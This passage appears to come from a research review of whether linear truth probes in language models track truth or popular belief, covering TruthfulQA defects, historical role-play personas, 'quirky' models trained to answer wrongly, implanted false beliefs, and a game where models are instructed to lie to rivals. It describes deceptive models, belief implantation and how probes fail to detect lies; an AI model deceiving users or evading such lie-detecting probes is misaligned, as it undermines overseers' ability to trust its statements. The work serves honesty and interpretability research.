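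Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to take this into account. Garg compares each probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input already allow, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input. The share of the available room that a probe recovers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor is 0.715 and the ceiling is 1, the probe in the smallest GPT-2 covers (0.80 − 0.715)/(1 − 0.715), or 30%, of the distance between them, and the one in Llama-3.2-3B covers 89%. The comparison is rough because the two papers did not use exactly the same answers, and Cho and colleagues had ruled out length as an explanation. Still, wording could explain much of the probe's success in the smallest model and little of it in the best one. Garg also re-examined four influential probing studies, one of them about truth, using a floor computed from the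 input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

Namjoo and colleagues also produced a cleaned version. They scored each pair by how strongly it reinforces the general difference in wording between true and false answers. They then removed the pair with the highest score, refitted the classifier and repeated this until the AUC was no higher than 0.53. Finally, they restored any removed pairs that didn't push the AUC back above that limit. The cleaned version has 476 pairs, and the classifier's AUC on it is 0.528.

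The cleaned set is a better test of a probe, but it controls for only the six features. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 4 billion parameters learned to pick the true answer 83% of the time without seeing the question. Some of that success probably reflects knowledge of the world, since an answer such as "Coughing can help stop a heart attack" can be judged without the question. The cleaning may also remove some of the most useful examples, because many misconceptions are most naturally corrected with a plain denial. Negating a matched set of ordinary statements would control for the word "not" without discarding those examples.

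In the older multiple-choice version, several false answers to a question also often resembled one another, so a test-taker could find the true one by picking the odd one out. Lin and colleagues introduced the two-choice version in 2025 to fix this. The problem matters less in probe studies, which usually present one answer at a time, but it could affect a study that puts all the options in the prompt.

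Some of the labels are questionable too. Lin and colleagues asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false answer to 100 questions, and the researcher disagreed with their labels on 7. Lin and colleagues also marked 6% of another researcher's answers as false. They suspect that both researchers made some mistakes, so the real error rate of the labels may be lower. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also reports incorrect reference answers. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed to questions whose answers change over time, such as which countries work longer hours than Mexico, and to one that asks whether the model is conscious.

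If 7% of the labels were wrong, a probe that tracked truth perfectly would score 93%, still far above what a probe that tracked common belief would score on real misconceptions. Errors at this rate therefore couldn't reverse a clear result, but they could matter when two probes' scores differ by only a few points.

Bang and colleagues also say that TruthfulQA has become saturated because developers' training data include it. A model that has seen the questions with their answers may represent these misconceptions as false unusually clearly, so its probe could do better on them than on other popular errors. Cho and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing 200 generated answers with the reference answers. None matched exactly and 13 matched in part, which suggests little word-for-word memorisation in what they tested. A model could still have learned the corrections from the benchmark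 and expressed them in its own words.

These defects also affect the earlier results on prompt wording and CCS. They are a reason to write new statements for the test, including both false statements that people believe and comparable false statements that they don't.

### Beliefs of past periods

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, published in June 2026 by Sturgeon, Africa and Black, comes closest to the four-way design. The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether a model that plays a historical character comes to represent that character's beliefs as true, so they needed false statements that people in the past had accepted. Their 15 personas were ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

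Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, wrote 120 statements per persona in each of several categories, and a newer version helped check them. Half concerned the persona's own field and half general knowledge of the period. Four categories correspond to the four combinations of truth and belief:

- truths that people of the period accepted
- truths that they rejected, such as germ theory for someone living before the 1850s
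- falsehoods that they believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves"
- falsehoods on similar topics that they would have recognised as false.

Sturgeon and colleagues fitted logistic-regression probes to 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, so the labels did not train the probes to classify old misconceptions as either true or false. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the main model and repeated the central tests on Qwen 3 8B.

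Without a persona, the probe on Llama gave average scores of +0.41 to the accepted truths, −1.10 to the believed falsehoods and −0.97 to the falsehoods that nobody of the period believed. (The scores are not limited to the range from 0 to 1, so they can be negative.) The believed falsehoods therefore scored 1.51 lower than the accepted truths, and slightly lower than the other falsehoods. If the probe had followed the beliefs of the period, they would have scored about as high as the accepted truths.

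At layer 30, the rejected truths scored 0.24 lower on average than the accepted truths, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). If the other scores come from the same layer, which the paper doesn't state, the rejected truths averaged about +0.17. The four averages then give β_T = 0.66 and β_B = 0.03, so truth affected the score about 20 times as much as past belief did. The rejected truths were not matched by topic to the accepted ones, so β_B is only a rough estimate.

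The layer 30 results may also be unreliable, because Sturgeon and colleagues fitted the probes to plain text but scored the new statements inside the formatting that marks a user's turn in a conversation. This change reduced the Llama probe to chance on Marks and Tegmark's own statements at layers 24 to 30. The probe still had an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56, so they used that layer for most of their main results. Before the model took on a persona, the believed falsehoods and the other falsehoods had nearly the same score at every layer they tested in both models. This supports the conclusion that past belief had little effect, although similar scores are weak evidence at layers where the probe doesn't work.

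### A separate direction for what people believed

The similar scores might have meant that the models didn't represent past belief at all. To check this, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate the believed falsehoods from the other falsehoods, and it was 95.2% accurate. The cosine between the two probes' directions was −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of this size would also be nearly perpendicular.

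They conclude that what a persona would endorse and what is true are distinct properties inside the model. If so, the truth probe did not pick up persona endorsement, even though it was available in the activations. This is the desired result, since the main worry about truth probes is that they will mix the two.

However, the new probe may have learned something other than belief. Under the instructions for writing the statements, the believed falsehoods were to be superseded theories and mainstream misconceptions, while the other falsehoods were to be invented historical claims, errors about familiar topics and myths that people had already debunked. A probe could tell many of these apart by recognising old scientific theories, such as phlogiston or the aether, without representing how many people accepted them. Historians could have rated how widely people held each belief, since a survey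 can't recover the opinions of 1882. Checking whether the probe's score rises with those ratings would be a stronger test than checking whether it separates two groups written to different instructions.

### What role-play and training changed

The researchers then had the models play the characters. When its instructions described a character in detail, Llama identified itself as that person every time. The scores of believed falsehoods then fell less than those of other falsehoods. At layer 56 the difference was 0.86, and it was positive for all 15 characters. Training the model on 300 answers written in character gave a difference of 0.93.

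Some of this effect had little to do with the particular character. When 32 biographical facts about the character replaced the description, the difference was 0.88 at layer 30. It was 0.67 when the facts came from other personas, and 0.33 when they were neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica. In Qwen, however, only the matching biography produced a positive difference.

These shifts show that the score depends partly on the character the model is playing. The believed falsehoods remained close to the other falsehoods, so the shifts don't amount to the model accepting the character's view. Other evidence also indicates that a truth probe's score changes with context, so a test of common belief should use the same instructions for all four kinds of statement.

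Deeper training had larger effects. The table compares three kinds of training in Llama. On the probe scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. To measure commitment, the researchers presented a false claim as the model's own statement, then either challenged the claim or asked a further question whose answer depended on it.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
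|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training, which also trains the model to describe itself as the character | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The third kind of training produces emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers begins to misbehave more widely. The probe figure for this training comes from statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, rather than from the beliefs of a past period. The figure for Open Character Training is also measured relative to other falsehoods. The table is therefore better evidence that training can change the probe's score than of the exact size of each effect.

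Open Character Training, unlike prompting, also lowered the probe's scores for truths that the character's period had rejected. The drop appeared only when the researchers refitted the probe to the trained model, whose truth direction had moved far from the original (a cosine of 0.40). Consistent with this, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before training.

For the models trained on in-character answers, the probe's score weakly predicted whether they would defend a claim, with a correlation of 0.21. They defended about 7% of the claims that scored one standard deviation below the average and about 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above it. This suggests that the score is somewhat related to a model's commitment to a claim.

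### Present-day misconceptions

The results without a persona are good evidence that this probe did not follow the beliefs of past periods, but much weaker evidence that it did not follow present-day beliefs. Few people now think that light travels through an aether, and those who have heard of the theory have usually heard that it is wrong. Modern opinion therefore agrees with the truth on most of these statements, so a probe that detected what people believe today would also score the accepted truths high and both kinds of falsehood low.

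The text that language models learn from has the same limitation. Most of it is modern, and an account of the aether or phlogiston nearly always explains that scientists abandoned the idea. A probe that detected agreement with most of this text would reject both theories. Some of the 1,800 believed falsehoods may be misconceptions that are still popular, but without a survey no one can identify them and score them separately.

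Sturgeon and colleagues matched the two kinds of falsehood by topic but not by likelihood, and they acknowledge that the probes may track coherence or the likelihood of a statement instead of belief. A quick check would be to add each statement's likelihood to the regression and see whether β_T changes. This would control for likelihood, but not for a more general sense of whether a statement fits modern knowledge.

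No probe study published by early October 2026 appears to have used present-day misconceptions with survey data on how many people believe them. TruthfulQA contains present-day misconceptions but lacks such data. The historical statements also lack it, and they are not widely believed today. The missing experiment would need few resources by the field's standards: about 200 statements, a survey, and probes already fitted to ordinary facts.

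Such an experiment would still not show whether a probe detects the truth or what most of the training text says. A survey measures what people think, but a model learns from what people write, and people often write about a popular misconception to correct it. Most adults might believe that red angers bulls while most articles on the subject say that it doesn't. A probe that rejected the claim could then be detecting either the truth or the view in most articles. Where developers make the training text available, counting how often it supports and contradicts each statement would help to distinguish the two explanations. Researchers can also control what the text says by training a model on false statements they choose.

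## Tests on models trained to give or hold false answers

TruthfulQA and the statements from past periods rely on errors that people already make. Researchers can also create errors by training or instructing a model to give or hold false answers about statements they choose. They then know both the true and the false answer for each statement and can measure which one a probe tracks. However, a model may represent these artificial errors differently from popular misconceptions.

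### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". This Alice is unrelated to the film expert in the prompts used against CCS. They trained each of eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 yes-or-no tasks, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

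| Task | What Bob's answer depends on |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its state or province? | Whether it is the largest city there |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Whether it is in the eastern hemisphere |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Did this person write this book? | Whether the first name is right |
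| Is this answer to a science question correct? | Whether it appears in the accompanying passage |
| Is this review positive? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second contains a word such as "not" |
| Is this sum correct? (five kinds of arithmetic) | Whether the first digit is one too high |

Bob therefore accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 23 + 45 = 68.

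The main test fits a probe in Alice's contexts and applies it in Bob's. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the probe could be tracking either, but in Bob's contexts the two differ. A harder version fits the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tests it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, with difficulty measured by, for example, the size of the numbers.

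Mallen and colleagues score each probe as Garg does, by how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling its AUC covers. The ceiling is the AUC of a probe fitted to correct labels in Alice's contexts. The floor is the AUC, measured against the truth, of a probe fitted to Bob's labels in Bob's contexts. On the hard questions, the ceiling averaged 0.87, and the floor averaged 0.53 because Bob's rules often give the right answer by accident. The best method had an AUC of 0.79 on these questions, covering 75% of the gap.

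| Method | Uses labels | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | yes | 89% | 75% |
| Mass-mean on contrast pairs | yes | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | yes | 81% | 68% |
| Mass-mean | yes | 76% | 69% |
| Mass-mean, corrected for spread | yes | 73% | 60% |
| CCS | no | 66% | 54% |
| Principal component analysis on contrast pairs | no | 66% | 54% |

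These figures come from the earliest layer at which each probe nearly reached its best performance on the kind of data it was trained on. The choice of layer matters because, in later layers, some probes trained with labels gave Bob's answers when Bob was speaking. CCS and principal component analysis rarely did this, but they were less accurate in Alice's contexts.

Unlabelled methods have an apparent advantage, as Burns had pointed out, because researchers can fit them on questions they can't answer. When Mallen and colleagues fitted CCS on all the examples, including Bob's hard ones, the share it recovered fell from 54% to 15%. The share recovered by principal component analysis fell to 36%. The researchers had used correct labels to decide which end of each direction meant "true", so a reversed sign doesn't explain the drops. One possible reason is that, with both speakers in the data,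 the current speaker's answer becomes a more prominent feature than the correct one. CCS was also sensitive to wording. In Mistral-7B it recovered 67% with one prompt template and −1% with a mixture of templates, while the share recovered by logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

The capitals task comes closest to a real misconception, since many people assume that a region's largest city is its capital. It is also one of the least informative tasks, because the models hardly learned Bob's error. As a result, the floor (0.89) was almost as high as the ceiling (0.93) on hard questions, and the recovered shares are too noisy to interpret.

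### How the model stores the two speakers' answers

Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues considered three hypotheses:

- Context-dependent knowledge: the model represents a speaker's answers only when that speaker is in the prompt. No probe could then recover the truth while Bob is speaking.
- Context-independent knowledge: the model represents both speakers' answers all the time.
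- The "chameleon" hypothesis: the model always represents the truth, or the view of some typical speaker, and adjusts its output to suit whoever is speaking.

The results count against the first hypothesis. A probe fitted with correct labels in Bob's contexts had an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's, so the correct answers were almost as easy to read when Bob was speaking. Probes meant to find Bob's answers were fitted to his labels in his contexts and applied in Alice's. They did not simply switch to the model's output there either, which favours the second hypothesis over the third. The evidence is weak, however, because several of Bob's rules concern simple properties of the text, such as whether a sentence contains "not", which a model probably represents whoever is speaking.

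The "typical speaker" in the third hypothesis matters most to the question of common belief, because a typical speaker is wrong about bulls. These experiments can't test that possibility, since the training taught Alice the correct answers.

The quirky models also differ from the common-belief problem in their labels. Alice's contexts include statements whose labels Bob would disagree with, such as 23 + 45 = 78, which is labelled false. The labels therefore separate truth from Bob's rule before the test begins, whereas ordinary probing datasets contain almost no statements that separate truth from common belief. The quirky models instead test whether a probe follows the answer the model is about to give.

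Fitting the probe only on statements where Alice and Bob agree, then testing it on those where they disagree, would be a small change that brings the test much closer to the problem. None of the five main transfer experiments does this, but the models and datasets are public. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge, but leave to future work, the related possibility that a model always relies on a process that doesn't track truth and goes wrong only on questions people can't check.

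### Falsehoods implanted through documents

Bob's name tells a quirky model when to be wrong. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried instead to change what a model takes to be true in general. They chose 24 false claims in four groups:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS
- events before that date
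- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- glaring errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbooks, from a world in which the claim is true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this with stating the claim in the instructions at the start of a conversation, using the most persuasive of 20 versions, and with AlphaEdit, which directly edits the weights that link a subject to a fact.

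They fitted a logistic-regression probe to 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and checked that it also worked on Marks and Tegmark's simple statements. They counted an implanted claim as a success only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the real answer as false. Document training and prompting both usually achieved this, except with the glaring errors. Direct editing did poorly in their tests overall, often changing one consequence of a claim and leaving the others unchanged.

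The two successful methods led to different behaviour. A prompted model often gave up the claim when another model argued against it or when told to rely on common sense, while a model trained on documents usually defended it. The probe gave similar scores in both cases, so a high score is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that could expose implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They then fitted each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false events after the training cut-off and three of the five before it.

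If a probe detects a false claim that a model was trained on, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves the claim. The researchers found that one of these probes partly responded to how normal a text seemed, and their synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

Models treated some implanted claims as true in one task and false in another, so there was no single truth value for a probe to detect. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

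Because this design fits the probe to the altered model, the probe can change along with the belief. In the later *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) avoided this problem by fitting a truth direction to the original Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and translations and their negations. They then trained copies of the model on four sets of 12,358 documents, each attributing a different main motive to people who use AI assistants, such as helping others or exploiting them. In each copy, the unchanged direction rated the claims that copy was trained on as more true than the competing ones, and the effect held when the claims were negated. People's motives are also closer to a matter of divided opinion than the temperature of an oven is.

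### When the probe is right about the model and wrong about the world

One of the implanted claims is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. After training on the documents, the model recommends 450°F, uses it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs and defends it in argument. If a probe scores this false claim as true, it is probably classifying the model's belief correctly. Slocum and colleagues interpret their results this way, taking a high probe error rate as a sign that the model genuinely believes the claim.

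The same result counts against the version of the common-belief explanation in which the probe tracks a fixed record of public opinion. Training the model didn't change public opinion about cakes, so such a probe would have kept classifying 450°F as false.

This test doesn't rule out the human simulator, because the new documents also change what the model would expect people to say. In a variant of the training that used conversations, one example stated that professional bakers "universally recognize" 450°F as the right temperature. The probe scores could be the same whether the model learned that 450°F is right or only that bakers say it is.

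Slocum and colleagues also put a warning at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. With the warning, the model's answers reflected glaringly false claims less often, but they reflected more plausible ones about as often as without it. A claim stayed out of the model's ordinary answers only when the researchers trained the model in conversations to pretend that the claim was true. If the same holds for popular myths, an article that repeats a myth under a one-line disclaimer may do little to correct the model. But most debunking articles argue against the myth throughout, which the experiment didn't test.

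### When every training example has two labels

The tests on quirky models don't show how a probe behaves when its training labels fit two descriptions equally well. Jayabahu tested this in September 2026 with the ally-and-rival game from the first section, in which the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every ally conversation.

A probe might also detect the letter or digit the model is about to output. To prevent this, each prompt in the main version assigns two random letters to the bit's values, for example L for 0 and K for 1. Gemma, Llama and Qwen models trained in five different set-ups lied to rivals in at least 99.6% of trials. At the final layer, probes fitted only to ally conversations had AUCs between 0.000 and 0.056 on rival conversations in all five set-ups, while probes fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

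On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. The two AUCs of any one probe must therefore add up to 1:

AUC for truth + AUC for the prescribed answer = 1.

A score of 0.006 for truth is a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Likewise, on a test made up only of commonly believed falsehoods and commonly rejected truths, a probe with an AUC of 0.2 for truth has an AUC of 0.8 for common belief.

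A probe can track the truth even when another feature has identical labels in its training data. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes fitted on ally data still tracked the truth in them, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Even in models where the probe failed at the final layer, it often ranked the bits perfectly at earlier layers. This agrees with the results from the quirky models, in which the middle layers were the most reliable.

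Jayabahu also tested 14 versions of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. Probes fitted separately to each version had AUCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on another version and used for all of them, had AUCs between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, both probes were 100% accurate on ally conversations, but on rival trials the separately fitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the single probe had an AUC of 0.986.

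Two probes that are both perfect on ordinary facts could disagree about misconceptions in the same way.

In the main game the prompt states the bit, but in another version the model has to infer it by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation could detect a stated bit by layer 4. In Gemma-2-9B, it stayed at chance on the inferred bit through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which suggests that a probe can detect something the model has computed. No model lied reliably in the inferred version, so it remains untested whether the near-zero scores at the final layer would also appear there.

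Fitting a probe on both kinds of conversation requires labelled examples of lying, which developers may not have if their model has never been caught lying. Common misconceptions are easier to label because anyone can look up a list of known ones, but the list would not include shared errors that nobody has noticed.

### Recovering the default belief during role-play

Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar problem in role-play, also in September 2026. They tested whether a probe tracks the beliefs of the model's ordinary assistant character or those of the character it is playing. Of the 15 characters they used, five could exist today (such as a flat-earther and an astrologer), five are fictional (such as a Party member from Orwell's *1984*) and five are historical (such as a Ptolemaic astronomer).

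Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once in character and once as the ordinary assistant. The models wrote the false answers themselves, whereas the researchers supplied the statements in the earlier study of historical personas.

In the first test, each answer comes after the prompt that produced it. Every false answer therefore comes after a description such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist," and a probe could do well by detecting the prompt. In the second test, both answers come after that description, so the truthful answer about the Moon landing is less likely and goes against the instructions. The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B, including the separate test in which the wrong answer complies with a formatting instruction and the right one doesn't.

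| What the researchers trained the probe on | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a conversation | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict supplied facts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
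| Statements plus answers that disobey an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed. Its training data include questions, such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, that follow an instruction to always answer "No". Answers are labeled according to the facts, so "Yes" counts as true here even though it disobeys the instruction and is very unlikely. This separates truth from obedience and likelihood, just as negated sentences separate truth from polarity.

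These extra examples helped more in Gemma 4 than in Llama. In Llama, most of the improvement over the plain-statement probe came from reading the activations at the end of the model's turn, which alone raised the AUC on the second test from 0.607 to 0.898. In Gemma 4, the conversational probe trained without the disobedient answers scored 0.215 on that test, while the new probe scored 0.988.

A probe can pass tests for known confounds and still be affected by others. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests for specific confounds, but 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

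Common belief could be one of the remaining confounds. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, and the public is right on most of them too. Most people think that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened and that bleeding weakens a patient. A probe that tracked common belief would therefore have done well on this dataset, so the score of 0.976 is not evidence against that possibility.

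### How closely these errors resemble common belief

Bob's errors come from a small adjustment to a finished model, and the implanted claims come from roughly 20 million tokens of text. A model learns a popular misconception from its original training text, along with everything else it learns about the subject. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well how firmly the claim took hold. How firmly an experimenter's error takes hold therefore depends on what the model already represents, and an error that contradicts this may never resemble a misconception learned in the original training.

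The probe tested by von Klinski and colleagues performed worst on fictional characters. In Gemma 3, its average AUC was 0.900 when both answers followed the character's prompt, but only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They suggest that the model was trained on so much text about these consistent fictional worlds that it entangles facts about them with facts about the real one. If so, probes may be less accurate on widely repeated falsehoods than on newly made ones, and the laboratory results would overstate how well probes work.

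In each model, Bob's errors also follow a single rule. Common beliefs about bulls, camels and Nero share no rule, so a model can't reproduce them by checking for a longitude or the word "not". It would need some general representation of what people think, and an experiment with a single rule can't show whether one exists. The prompt or the training also marks where the model's behaviour changes. Mallen and colleagues compared probe outputs across layers with those on Alice's easy questions, and could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. A model that repeats a misconception is behaving normally, so this kind of detector may not flag it.

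People and texts also disagree about real misconceptions, whereas in these tests Bob always follows his rule and nearly all the documents about the 450°F cake agree with one another. For example, 70% of people might accept a claim while half the articles about it deny it. Kumar and colleagues found that a model's stated beliefs shifted even when documents describing exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text, but those documents were one-sided, unlike the large amount of conflicting text about a real misconception.

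Researchers could build these features into the training text. Suppose they invented an island and wrote documents about 1,000 facts of its history and geography. On 800 facts, the islanders' opinions would agree with the surveys and ships' logs. On the other 200, between 60% and 90% of the islanders would be wrong, and the outcomes of voyages and harvests would depend on the truth. The researchers could vary how often the documents repeat each opinion, to separate what most islanders think from what most of the text states. They would fit a probe to the 800 facts and test it on the 200. If the model could use the logs to predict where a ship would run aground, but the probe's output still matched the islanders' majority opinion, the probe would be detecting common belief.
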